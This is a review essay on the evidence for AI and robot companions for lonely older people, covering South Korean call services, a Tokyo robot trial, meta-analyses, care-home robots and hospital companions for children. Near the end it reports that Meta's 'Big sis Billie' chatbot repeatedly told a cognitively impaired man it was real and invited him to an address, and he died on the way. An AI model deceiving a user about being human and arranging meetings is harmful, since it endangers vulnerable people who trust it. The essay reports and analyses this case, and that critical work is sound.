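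The transcripts are stronger evidence that memory mattered to at least some people. In his fourth call, one man angrily said CareCall was an answering machine. After it began asking about his back pain, he opened up, and by the ninth call he was telling it about his psychiatric medication. A woman whose version had no memory told it to "stop playing the recording" and hung up without speaking on the next four calls.

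CareCall's memory of users' health problems could be unpleasant for people whose conditions would not improve. It kept asking an 86-year-old woman about her back, and she kept replying that she was too old to get better. Another user wanted it to pretend not to know that he had been ill.

### Company and surveillance in one conversation

Asking someone about a sore leg can comfort them and provide information for their welfare record. The two purposes often support each other, because people say more to a machine they like, and what they say may help a welfare worker decide whom to phone first. Hyodol can also supply information without asking anything. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* based its depression screening only on ordinary use of the doll.

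The purposes conflict when someone wants company but does not want to be monitored. One CareCall user found its questions about his blood pressure medication too personal, so he usually said, "I'm doing alright". That protected his privacy, but it could make him look healthier on the dashboard than he was. If someone misses enough calls in a row, a public officer gets in touch. This is sensible because the person may have collapsed, but it makes the calls hard to refuse quietly.

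More people can hear these conversations than a user might expect. CLOVA (2024) confirms that social workers receive CareCall's recordings as well as its analysis. A quality manager on the development team also monitored the logs, and researchers later studied them. In the Hyodol study, researchers transcribed everything the participants said to the doll, including the men's confessions of unhappiness. The participants had consented to the research, but many seemed to value the doll as a listener that would not judge them, and over eight months of conversation they could easily forget that people would hear what they said.

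Jo and colleagues point out that letting CareCall users delete their histories could remove a warning that somebody needed help. But that risk falls mainly on the users, who may reasonably prefer to take it.

### Reported rescues and harms

There is little evidence that either system has rescued anyone. Two of the part-time workers in Seoul told Jo and colleagues that they had learned from the recordings that users had been in hospital, and had phoned to ask what had happened and offer support. These are recollections from interviews, and in both cases the users had evidently reached hospital without CareCall's help. The lunch programme is a better example of a practical benefit, but it is also based on one developer's recollection. Showing that the calls prevent deaths would require comparing many similar people who do and don't receive them.

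The evidence of harm is no stronger. CareCall's developers described its rude remarks, but nobody measured how often they occurred or how they affected people. The increase in loneliness among Hyodol's middle-aged users comes from only a few men. Losing a doll could also hurt users. Older participants in that study told their dolls things like "I feel lonely without you", and the researchers took the dolls back after eight months.

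## A robot trial in Tokyo and what the pooled trials show

The figures from New York and South Korea come mostly from surveys and studies without a control group. Murayama and Takase instead ran a randomised controlled trial in and around Tokyo. They chose at random who got a robot, so the two groups should have differed at the start only by chance.

### Four weeks with BOCCO emo

Murayama and Takase recruited from February 2023 to June 2024, partly through flyers at community centres. The flyers invited older people to have daily conversations with a robot and did not stress loneliness. Of the 76 people assessed, three were not lonely enough to take part. A computer assigned 36 of the remaining 73 to four weeks with BOCCO emo and 37 to a control group that got nothing during the trial but could have the robot afterwards. Five people dropped out, leaving 34 in each group.

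Staff from SECOM, one of the two companies running the service, installed the robot and taught participants to use it. Every morning and evening it delivered a prepared quiz, small task or nature-themed message, and the human operators replied to whatever the participant said next. It also gave reminders about medicines and appointments, and relatives could type messages for it to read aloud. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, ranging from one to 18.

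Average loneliness on the 20-to-80 UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points in the robot group, from 41.2 to 37.4, and by 0.6 points in the control group. The control group's fall is an estimate of what would have happened without the robot, so the robot's effect is the difference, 3.1 points. (The control group's published averages, 39.3 and 38.9, imply a fall of 0.4 instead. Rounding does not fully explain the discrepancy, which hardly affects the result.) The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.4 to 5.9 points, so it narrowly excludes zero.

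A fall of 3.1 points is equivalent to changing about three of the twenty answers by one step, for example from "sometimes" to "rarely". Murayama and Takase assumed a meaningful difference of 7 points when they calculated their sample size. The observed effect is less than half of that, and even the largest effect within the interval is below 7 points.

The 7-point figure came from an earlier trial of Paro, the robotic seal, not from research on how large a change a lonely person would notice, so three points may still be worth having. Murayama and Takase suggest that the effect was smaller than Paro's because Japanese people tend to suppress negative emotions, or because their participants lived at home rather than in a care facility. The Paro trial may also have overestimated the benefit, as small trials with striking results often do.

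Psychological wellbeing, measured on a 25-point scale, improved by 1.9 points more with the robot. This is weaker evidence, because it was one of seven secondary outcomes and the other six, including depression, showed no significant difference. A robot with no effect on seven unrelated outcomes would still have about a 30% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one.

Both groups reported about 37 contacts a month with family and friends before and after the trial, and the change differed between groups by only 0.1 contacts. But the confidence interval runs from 7.6 fewer contacts to 7.8 more, so the robot could have reduced human contact by about a fifth without the trial detecting it. The trial also included only four men, so it cannot show whether the robot works for men, who make up most of the world's prisoners.

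### The people behind the robot

One 90-year-old participant said that talking to BOCCO was "similar to interpersonal communication". People wrote BOCCO's replies, so the trial tested human attention delivered through a machine.

Murayama and Takase argue that their findings probably apply to automated robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. Similar descriptions aren't enough to show that automated robots reduce loneliness by the same amount. Testing this would require giving every participant the same robot and randomly assigning either a person or a language model to write the replies.

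SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a related experiment by psychologists at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a highly supportive AI companion or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal. Students may respond differently from 82-year-olds living alone, but the result is a reason not to credit software with what the Tokyo operators achieved, since they were also strangers sending messages.

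### When the control group got its turn

Murayama and Takase (2026), in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, combined the original robot group with the controls who later used the robot. Loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points across these 67 people while they had the robot. If it still fell by 3.7 points in the original group, it must have fallen by only about 1.5 points in the former controls.

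However, in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for characteristics such as age and health, the former controls improved by 3.2 points more than the original group. Adjustment can change a comparison, but such a large reversal is odd, and Murayama and Takase also find the difference between the groups hard to explain. The second phase therefore does little to confirm the first.

Individual results ranged from an 18-point fall in loneliness to a 13-point rise. People who had less contact with family and friends beforehand tended to improve more, by about 2 points for each step down a three-step scale of contact. If this pattern held up, it would strengthen the case for offering such a service to people in enforced isolation. But this analysis had no comparison group, and the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. They present the finding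 as a hypothesis for future trials.

### Eight trials in one estimate

Combining trials in a meta-analysis can give a more precise estimate. In *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to November 2025 and found eight, with 611 participants in total. The Tokyo trial is not among them, perhaps because people rather than AI wrote the robot's replies.

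The trials used different questionnaires, so Gou and colleagues converted each result to a common unit called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score with the machine − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. J is a correction for small samples, equal to about 0.98 in a trial of 50 people. Higher scores mean more depression or loneliness, so a negative g favours the machine. If the standard deviation on the UCLA scale is 10, a g of −0.25 means a loneliness score 2.5 points lower.

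For depression, seven trials gave a combined g of −0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.02. This is a small effect, which would be less than one point on a 15-point depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 3.

For loneliness, three trials with 190 people gave a g of −0.67, with an interval from −2.57 to 1.23. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, that range goes from a 26-point fall to a 12-point rise. The meta-analysis therefore does not establish whether the machines reduce loneliness, and an effect like the one in the Tokyo trial would fall well inside the interval.

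The trials also disagreed much more about loneliness than about depression. Gou and colleagues measured this with I², the percentage of the variation between trial results that goes beyond what chance would produce. The usual formula is:

I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q

Q is the sum of the squared distances between each trial's result and the combined result, with more weight given to more precise trials. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of trials minus one. If the trials differed only by chance, Q would on average equal df, and I² would be close to zero. I² was 10.7% for depression and 89% for loneliness. The loneliness figure implies a Q of about 18, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.

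### Why three trials leave such a wide interval

A 95% confidence interval extends on each side of the estimate by a multiple of the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The usual multiplier, 1.96, works well when researchers know how much results vary from trial to trial, but three trials allow only a rough estimate of that variation. Gou and colleagues therefore used the Hartung–Knapp method, which applies a larger multiplier when there are few trials. For three trials, which leave two degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 4.30.

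The published interval extends 1.90 on each side of −0.67. The cautious method uses a multiplier of about 4.3, so the standard error must be about 0.44. A multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from about −1.54 to 0.20, which is less than half as wide but still inconclusive.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose three equally weighted trials find g values of −1.5, −0.5 and 0. Their average is −0.67 and none favours the control group, yet the Hartung–Knapp interval runs from −2.56 to 1.23, almost the same as the published interval. Nine trials with the same average and spread would give an interval from −1.25 to −0.08, which excludes zero. More trials could therefore show whether there is an effect, even if their results varied just as much.

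Gou and colleagues offer several reasons why machines might fail to relieve loneliness, for example that software cannot offer a mutual relationship or replace a lost social network. These reasons may be correct, but the three trials have not yet shown that machines do fail.

### What the machines actually did

Little of this research tested open conversation. These are the eight trials that Gou and colleagues combined:

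| Device or programme | Country | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computerised cognitive training | Spain | 142 | Depression |
| Sil-Bot, a robot used in cognitive training | South Korea | 135 | Depression |
| Paro in group sessions | Taiwan | 118 | Depression and loneliness |
| PIO, a social robot, in dementia day care | South Korea | 66 | Depression |
| Alexa voice assistant | United States | 50 | Depression and loneliness |
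| Paro in individual sessions | Australia | 43 | Depression |
| Pepper, a humanoid robot, in care homes | United Kingdom | 33 | Loneliness |
| Companion robot for people with dementia | New Zealand | 24 | Depression |

The Spanish and Sil-Bot trials enrolled 277 of the 611 people and tested cognitive training, which exercises skills such as memory. The Alexa and Pepper trials, which come closest to testing a machine as a conversation partner, enrolled 83 in total.

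The improvement in depression also seems to come more from cognitive training than from companionship. Programmes focused on cognitive training had a g of −0.40 (interval −0.62 to −0.19), while those focused on companionship had a g of −0.07 (interval −0.47 to 0.33). The intervals overlap, so training may not work better, but the pooled benefit for depression is poor evidence for buying a companion.

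It is also unclear whether the setting matters. Gou and colleagues analysed homes and institutions separately and found no significant effect on depression in either.

### The Alexa trial

In the American trial, Shade, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Older Adults' Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, gave participants an Amazon Echo Dot, a small smart speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, although Gou and colleagues describe the trial as a test of a conversational robot. The 50 participants lived alone, had chronic muscle or joint pain and were 79 years old on average. Four in five had a college degree, and none had used a voice assistant before.

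For 12 weeks, the researchers encouraged them to say "Alexa, start my routine" every morning and evening. Alexa then greeted them and ran through a sequence of activities the researchers had set up. A standard group of 24 received general meditations, games, music and jokes. An enhanced group of 26 heard their own names, meditations for their type of pain, and their favourite music and style of joke. The enhanced group started 75% of the suggested routines, compared with 60% in the standard group.

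Both groups had Alexa, one with personalised routines and the other with standard ones, so comparing them could not show whether Alexa itself reduced loneliness. Yet the trial is one of only three behind the pooled loneliness result, which Gou and colleagues describe as a comparison between AI and control conditions.

Zhang and Qin report that loneliness fell significantly in the enhanced group and that depression scores fell in both groups. This does not establish that personalisation reduced loneliness, which would require comparing the two groups' changes. Shade, Yan and colleagues (2023) made that comparison for pain in *INTERACTIVE VOICE ASSISTANT ROUTINES*. In early results from 37 participants, pain fell slightly overall, with no significant difference between the groups.

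The trial's registration record, copied on trials.co, lists loneliness and pain as main outcomes. It defines moderate loneliness as a UCLA score of 28 to 43, and the average Tokyo participant scored in that range.

### Why another meta-analysis found a benefit

The other large meta-analysis of 2026, by Satake and colleagues, did find that loneliness fell. It covered older people without cognitive impairment who used conversational machines, including robots, smart speakers and chatbots. Across ten studies, loneliness improved by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Depression improved by 0.46. Positive numbers favour the machine here, the reverse of the convention Gou and colleagues used.

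The result differs mainly because Satake and colleagues measured how much users changed from before to after, without subtracting any change in a control group. They had planned to compare groups but found too few suitable studies. They divided the average change by the standard deviation of individual changes. This calculation requires the correlation between people's scores before and after, which the studies didn't report, so the researchers assumed it was 0.5. Assuming 0.3 or 0.7 instead made little difference.

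Neither meta-analysis included the Tokyo trial, but the robot would appear more than twice as effective under one's method as under the other's. The method of Satake and colleagues would use only the robot group's 3.7-point fall, giving an improvement of about 0.36. Gou and colleagues compared groups on their final scores, which in Tokyo were 37.4 and 38.9. Because the robot group was lonelier at the start, this gap is only 1.5 points, or a g of about −0.14.

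As in New York and South Korea, some of the before-and-after improvement may have come from people joining at a low point or from the researchers' attention. In Tokyo, the control group improved only about a sixth as much as the robot group, so these effects may not explain all of the improvement, though they may have been larger in other studies.

The two meta-analyses also covered different people and machines. Gou and colleagues included several trials in people with dementia, along with Paro and cognitive training. Their loneliness result came from three studies rather than ten, which helps explain their much wider interval. The two results are compatible, because an improvement of 0.35 lies well within that interval.

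Satake and colleagues are cautious about how much their result means. Depression scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on a 15-point scale, less than the roughly 2 points they cite as the smallest change the scale can detect with modest confidence.

A third review, *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), counted results instead of combining them. Six of the nine studies reported a significant fall in loneliness, but a count ignores the size of the effects, and three of the nine had no comparison group. Counting can also understate the benefit, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The studies had 32 participants on average, and one of the three without a significant result tested just a single session.

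### Tests of language-model companions

The pooled results say almost nothing about language models. The one language-model study in the review by Satake and colleagues did not report the averages they needed, so it contributed nothing to their estimate. It was not randomised either, and only four people completed the ChatGPT part, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*

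Newer studies are larger, but their results are mixed. Zhang and Qin describe a 2026 study in which 30 older people living alone had an AI care robot for two months and 30 did not. Loneliness, social isolation and depression improved more in the group with the robot. In another study, 120 older people living alone became less lonely and less anxious over three months with an AI voice chatbot. But in an eight-week experiment with 110 people, a chatbot designed to help prevent dementia had no significant effect on isolation. Zhang and Qin do not specify whether these three systems ran on language models.

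They do identify one robot that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. After its developers made it respond faster, users found it easier to use and more natural to talk to, but their ratings of its companionship changed little. More fluent conversation may therefore not be enough to make a machine a better companion.

In a randomised experiment from November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who took the longer break became slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to a lonely person who uses an AI companion. Such a person may also have far fewer people to turn to without it.

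There are more randomised trials of chatbots that deliver therapy exercises than of open-ended companions, according to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review. A chatbot could teach someone to manage anxious thoughts without being good company.

### Blinding, comparison groups and follow-up

People in a robot trial know whether they have a robot, whereas a dummy pill can hide who received the treatment in a drug trial. Only they can report how lonely they feel, and someone who enjoyed the robot or wanted to please the researchers might report less loneliness than they felt. In Tokyo the analysts did not know which group was which, but the participants did. SECOM's staff also handed out the final questionnaire when they collected the robot, so a polite participant may have hesitated to seem ungrateful.

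This problem affects research on loneliness generally. Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, reviewed 79 studies of interventions ranging from choirs to technology for people living outside care homes. They rated all 24 randomised trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew their group and reported their own loneliness. Gou and colleagues used the same rating tool but judged most of their trials to be at low risk. A "low risk" label therefore does not necessarily mean that a trial had solved the blinding problem.

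Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing two versions of a machine without telling participants which one the researchers expect to work better. The Alexa trial could have done this, but such a comparison cannot show whether either version is better than having no machine.

A control group that receives nothing can show whether the whole package helped, but not which part of it did. The Tokyo participants received installation visits, training and a helpline as well as the robot, and any of these might comfort a lonely person. The controls also knew they would have to wait for a robot, and disappointment could have kept their loneliness scores up. A better comparison would be a daily phone call from the same operators. If the robot did no better than the call, the benefit would probably come from the operators, and a care provider could do without the robot.

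The trials were also short. Those that Gou and colleagues combined lasted two to 12 weeks, and the longest study that Satake and colleagues reviewed lasted four months. Only 21 of the 79 studies that Bergsträsser and colleagues reviewed reported a follow-up period. The Tokyo trial measured loneliness when the robot left but did not check on participants afterwards, so it cannot show whether the benefit lasted or whether participants missed the robot. Novelty could also explain some of the improvement because the trial lasted only four weeks, whereas a care home resident or a prisoner might live with a companion for years.

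## Robots and chatbots in care homes, and residents with dementia

Care home residents live among other people, but up to 42% of them are lonely, according to *Humanoid robot intervention vs. treatment as usual for loneliness* (Lavin, Lesage and colleagues, 2022). A trial record in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR) cites a study in which less than a third of residents had a friend in the home. Dementia makes friendships harder to keep. It also makes companion machines harder to evaluate, because people with advanced dementia often cannot complete a loneliness questionnaire. The main trials recruited people who could complete one.

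### Pepper and the CARESSES trial

Pepper, the humanoid robot used in one of the three pooled loneliness trials, is about four feet tall. Researchers in the CARESSES project programmed it to adapt its conversation to a person's cultural background. In 2019, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues tested it in eight care homes in England and one in Japan (*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, 2021).

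The software started with a record of whether the resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese, and loaded greetings and topics to match. With an English resident, Pepper might wave hello and bring up football, Hollywood films or the Second World War. If the resident liked a topic, the software treated related ones as likely to interest them too. Pepper could also play music and videos, run memory games and call relatives. No hidden operator controlled it, but researchers nearby watched and listened for safety. The residents knew this and may have spoken less freely.

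Recruitment was difficult. Care staff nominated 134 residents, and screening left 99. Of these, 45 agreed to take part but only 33 completed the trial, fewer than the 45 planned in *The CARESSES study protocol*. The most common reason for declining was tiredness. Three residents objected to robots in care homes, and three families refused consent. The researchers also excluded people with severe dementia, so the 33 were probably among the healthier residents.

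Twelve of the 33 residents had the fully adapted Pepper, 11 had a limited version and 10 had no robot. The researchers assigned the groups at random. The limited version started with generic topics, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling, but it learned individual tastes over time. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, or 18 hours at most. Gou and colleagues' meta-analysis lists six sessions a week, which would double that total. Residents did not know which version of the robot they had, so the comparison between the two versions was blinded, which is rare in research on loneliness.

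| Group | People | Loneliness (8 to 32), before and after | Emotional wellbeing (0 to 100), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully adapted Pepper | 12 | 14.9, 14.3 | 83.0, 89.3 |
| Limited Pepper | 11 | 18.8, 17.2 | 74.2, 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 15.7, 16.5 | 82.8, 67.6 |

Higher wellbeing scores are better. Loneliness did not change significantly in any group, and the robot users did not differ significantly from the residents without a robot. Loneliness fell slightly more with the limited version than with the fully adapted one, so there is no sign that cultural adaptation relieved it. However, the limited group started out lonelier and had more room to improve. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the small falls might become more meaningful with longer use, which is possible, but differences this small easily arise by chance in groups of 10 to 12 people. The trial could have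 detected only a very large effect, so it doesn't show that Pepper fails to relieve loneliness.

Emotional wellbeing did differ significantly between residents with and without a robot, but mostly because it declined among those without one. The fully adapted group improved by 6.3 points while the group without a robot fell by 15.2, so the fall accounts for about 70% of the gap. The standard deviation in the group without a robot rose from 13 to 30, probably because a few residents became much worse. For example, eight people scoring about 82 and two scoring about 10 would produce the same average and nearly the same spread. An infection or a bereavement could cause such a decline in two frail people within a fortnight. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have felt low because they saw others receive a robot.

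Emotional wellbeing was also the only one of twelve outcomes to differ significantly, and the results on a related measure were less favourable. When residents rated how far emotional problems limited their daily activities, the limited-Pepper group worsened by 27 points out of 100 and the group without a robot by 20. If having Pepper in the room protected residents' mood, both robot groups should have done better than the group without one.

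### Group sessions with Paro

A Taiwanese trial of Paro, the robotic seal, found a much clearer effect on loneliness. *Effect of a Group-Based Personal Assistive RObot (PARO) Robot Intervention* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 118 people with mild dementia, recruited from four day care centres rather than care homes. The Paro group attended one 30-minute session a week for six weeks, a total of three hours, which is a sixth of the maximum in the Pepper trial.

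Loneliness, depression and wellbeing improved in the Paro group compared with the control group, and the improvement continued a month after the sessions ended. The result was far stronger for loneliness (F = 54.7) than for depression (F = 3.4). The F statistic compares the difference between the groups' changes with the ordinary variation between people. Such a large effect from three hours with a robotic seal is surprising, and it probably helps explain why the results of the three loneliness trials pooled by Gou and colleagues varied so much.

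Some of the benefit may have come from the company of others in the group rather than from Paro, the robot seal. *The effect of social robots on depression and loneliness* combined eight randomised trials in long-term care and found that group activities with robots reduced depression more than individual ones did. Comparing group sessions with Paro to equally long group sessions with an ordinary soft toy would help separate the robot's effect from the group's.

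### Telephone companions, voice assistants and the Suzhou robots

Newer companions can hold open-ended conversations, but research on them in care homes has barely started. RiverSpring Living, a senior community in the Bronx, has piloted Meela, an AI companion that residents talk to by telephone. *AI companion helps older adults combat loneliness* (Powell, 2025) described the pilot in September 2025. Nearly 70 residents were taking part, according to CBS News' *AI companion helps Bronx senior living facility residents combat loneliness*. Meela remembers earlier conversations and can suggest events from the home's activity calendar, such as bingo. Its developers do not allow it to give legal, financial or medical advice.

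Marvin Marcus, an 83-year-old resident, calls Meela about three times a week to talk about sport and music. RiverSpring offers plenty of activities, but other people's eyes glaze over when he talks about sport in detail. "Meela doesn't have eyes," he told CBS News. His isolation comes from a lack of people who share his interests, so a machine that will discuss the Buffalo Bills indefinitely may suit him well.

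RiverSpring's medical director, Zachary Palace, told CBS News that the home had found a statistically significant reduction in anxiety and depression. The published evidence is more limited. *Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) describes a four-week feasibility study of a telephone companion, probably Meela. The researchers approached 33 people, most of them in nursing homes and assisted living. Of these, 28 enrolled and 23 completed both the initial and final assessments.

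LeadingAge's *AI Companions Are Having a Moment* reports that among participants with more serious depressive symptoms, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 5.7 points. LeadingAge is an association of care providers, and RiverSpring, which collaborated on the study, is a patron of its technology centre. A fall that size would matter to a patient, but these participants, like some in New York and South Korea, may have joined at a low point. The researchers said larger, controlled studies were still needed.

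Zubatiy and colleagues are at an even earlier stage with Robin, a companion for assisted living residents that runs on a small Amazon speaker. Some conversations have lasted more than five minutes, with dozens of turns. A former English teacher compared Robin to "a student who used SparkNotes", a website of study summaries, when it discussed her book. The researchers have not yet published results on loneliness.

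The evidence from Suzhou, in eastern China, so far consists of one resident's account and the operators' descriptions. 紫牛新闻's *养老公寓里住了个机器“小孙子”，八旬老人不再孤单！* (2026), a local news report from 1 December, features Ms Liu, an 87-year-old who had lived with a wheeled companion robot in a retirement apartment for a month. At first she found it odd and didn't much like it. Now it follows her around the room, sings while she plays the zither and chats about the historical programmes she watches. She says she feels empty after a day without it.

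The robot also passes on requests for help, and the building's manager says that staff can arrive within three minutes. At another home in the same district, 27 robotics companies are testing products with residents. The operator removes identifying details from residents' comments before they go to the developers. The companies want to know whether their products work and appeal to residents. Their findings may lead to better robots, but would not show whether residents are less lonely.

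Some better tests are on the way. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025) registers a trial in long-term care that compares two modes of the robot LOVOT. In one mode it moves around and approaches people, and in the other it sits still and responds only to touch. A third group has no robot. If residents do better with the active mode than the quiet one, the robot's active behavior probably matters, since both groups have the same novel object in the room. *Impacts of Kebbi Robot Intervention for Older Adults with Mild Dementia* (2024) registers another controlled trial in long-term care. Neither record includes results.

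### When a resident takes the machine for a person

Marcus used to insist on calling Meela "it" but now says "she". Zubatiy and colleagues write that in their earlier research they took this kind of language as evidence that a device had become part of someone's daily life. Marcus knows that Meela isn't a person, but a resident with dementia who says "she" may believe they are talking to a woman.

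A care home in south-west France is testing a system that invites this belief. Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026) describes a care assistant handing a phone to Mme R., an 83-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. She hears her grandson Bastien, played by an AI called Livana. She tells him she is very well, asks how he is and proudly says she has paid her taxes, something she says many times a day. After about ten minutes she tires of the call and hands back the phone.

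Seven of the home's 29 residents with Alzheimer's are trying Livana. Relatives set it up with the home's psychologist and supply happy memories for it to talk about. The home uses it to calm very agitated residents without medication, and sometimes to occupy them when there are too few staff. The director says it will never replace a professional. The home has not published any measurements of Livana's effect.

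The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that people benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about their relationship with it. He held that indulging this delusion violates a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that designing a robot to encourage the delusion is unethical. *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, extended the argument to aged care. They argued that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that trying to substitute imitations for real social contact is wrong.

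The disagreement is partly about what makes a life go well. Most people want their grandchildren to love them, and would not settle for a convincing imitation even if they never found out. On that view, Mme R. lacks something important during the call, however much she enjoys it. Someone who thinks only experiences matter would see no loss as long as the call leaves her happier.

### Comfort, pretence and disclosure

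One reply to the Sparrows is that comfort can justify deception. Andreas Matthias, in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), set out four conditions under which a robot's deception would be morally permissible, and argued that it can sometimes even be right. Dementia carers already face similar choices. When a widow asks where her husband is, telling her that he has died may cause fresh grief every time, so many carers change the subject or play along. An important difference with Livana is that the widow's false belief comes from her illness, whereas the home creates Mme R.'s belief that Bastien has phoned, if she does believe it.

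Another reply is that users often aren't deceived, because they are willingly pretending. Mark Coeckelbergh's *How to Describe and Evaluate "Deception" Phenomena* (2018) compared talking machines to stage magic, which an audience can enjoy without believing in it. Ms Liu in Suzhou seems to be pretending in this way, and it would be patronising to accuse anyone of deceiving her. She calls her robot a little grandson and teases it for being lazy, but she told the reporter that a machine is not a real person.

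Pretending requires knowing the truth, so pretence cannot justify giving a companion to someone who doesn't understand what it is. Many people with dementia are somewhere between understanding and not understanding. A resident may understand an explanation at breakfast and have forgotten it by the afternoon, so telling them once, when the companion arrives, is not enough. LeadingAge says that older people should know "clearly and consistently" when they are talking to AI. That rule is sensible for Marcus, but reminding Mme R. during every call might only confuse or upset her.

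The argument from comfort becomes stronger in advanced dementia, since an honest explanation may no longer do any good. But it depends on evidence that the resident is comforted. If she cannot describe her feelings, staff have to judge from her behaviour, for example whether she becomes calmer and whether she reaches for the phone or pushes it away. A person can enjoy a conversation without following all of it. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a Canadian pilot in which 19 people with Alzheimer's generally liked talking to a robot, although these conversations contained more misunderstandings than those with humans. A call can also do harm after it ends. Mme R. might wait for a visit that the AI mentioned, or she might be hurt when the real Bastien knows nothing about the call.

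Sparrow's argument also changes, because a duty to see the world accurately cannot bind someone whose illness prevents it. Mme R. does nothing wrong by enjoying the call. If anyone does wrong, it is the people who set it up. They may be disrespecting her even if she never notices, just as it is wrong to mock someone who cannot understand the joke. Relatives usually have to decide for her, and they may find it hard to separate her comfort from their own relief.

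How much a false belief matters also depends on what the machine can do. A resident who thinks Paro is a live seal may worry about feeding it, but an AI grandson can promise to visit on Sunday unless its developers prevent it. The Suzhou robot could cause a different confusion, because relatives can speak through it from a distance. A resident with dementia may have no way to tell whether they are hearing their own daughter or software.

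The argument from comfort therefore supports trying less deceptive options before imitating a living relative. The real Bastien could record messages, or Livana could use its own name and voice. Researchers at Broca hospital in Paris are testing Miroki, an orange robot with large ears and a cartoon-like face that people are unlikely to mistake for a relative. If one of these options calms Mme R. as well as the imitation does, comfort no longer justifies the imitation.

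### Does a companion need to seem human?

Research from Singapore suggests that an AI companion can appeal to older people without seeming human. 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026) describes a study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked to Ami Chat, a voice chatbot built on a language model. It appears on screen as a cartoon of a friendly Singaporean woman. The researchers then asked them how willing they would be to use such a chatbot in daily life.

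Practical factors, such as ease of use and health, explained 26% of the variation in people's willingness to use Ami Chat. Three measures of the social side of the conversation explained another 27%. People were more willing to use the chatbot if it seemed genuine and if talking to it felt like chatting with a friend. But among people who found the conversation equally close, those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were less willing to use it. Yow Wei Quin, who led the research, suggests that people may want a chatbot to converse well without pretending to be a person.

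This is a reason to doubt that a companion has to imitate a human to be attractive. It is weaker evidence about care homes, because the participants lived independently and used the chatbot only once, in a controlled setting. They could also judge how humanlike it was and decide they disliked that, which a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to do. People who rated their health as worse were more willing to use the chatbot, a pattern the researchers linked partly to difficulty concentrating. Some of the keenest users may therefore be among those who find it hardest to keep track of what they are talking to.

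### The death of a Meta chatbot user

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot he believed was a woman. He had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. Reuters reported in August 2025 that he had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious AI persona created by Meta, on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. His wife tried to persuade him to stay at home. He fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

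Big sis Billie was a consumer product that no care provider had chosen or supervised. Wongbandue also lived at home and could leave when he wanted, unlike residents of a locked dementia unit. His death is not evidence of how often companions in care homes mislead people, and a home could choose a system that never claims to be human and never arranges a meeting.

The case does show that a written disclosure may do little to protect someone with cognitive impairment. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen, and later ones contradicted it. Staff in a locked unit would probably have prevented the journey, but a resident with the same belief might still have packed a bag and waited by the door.

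## Long-term patients in hospital and after discharge

The best-documented studies of companion machines for hospital patients involve children. A young patient may have a parent at the bedside but cannot leave, and infection rules can keep friends away. In the main trials, hospital staff spoke through the machine, so the systems were operator-mediated, like the BOCCO emo service in Tokyo.

### Huggable, a robotic teddy bear

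Huggable, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a teddy bear with a smartphone inside that displays animated eyes. *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that randomly assigned 54 patients aged 3 to 10 to meet the robot, an animated version of the bear on a tablet or an ordinary plush bear. *Huggable* (Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017), which analysed videos from the same trial, reports that all the patients were staying at Boston Children's Hospital for at least 48 hours. Twenty-four were on the cancer and blood disease unit, and nine were on the bone marrow transplant unit, where patients often spend weeks in protective isolation because their immune systems are weak.

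Child life specialists, hospital staff who use play to help children cope with treatment, spoke through the robot or tablet. One sat outside the room and watched through a camera, while software raised the pitch of their voice. This specialist chatted with the child about likes and dislikes, sang nursery rhymes and played I Spy. A second specialist stayed at the bedside. The plush bear group had only the bedside specialist, who worked the bear as a puppet.

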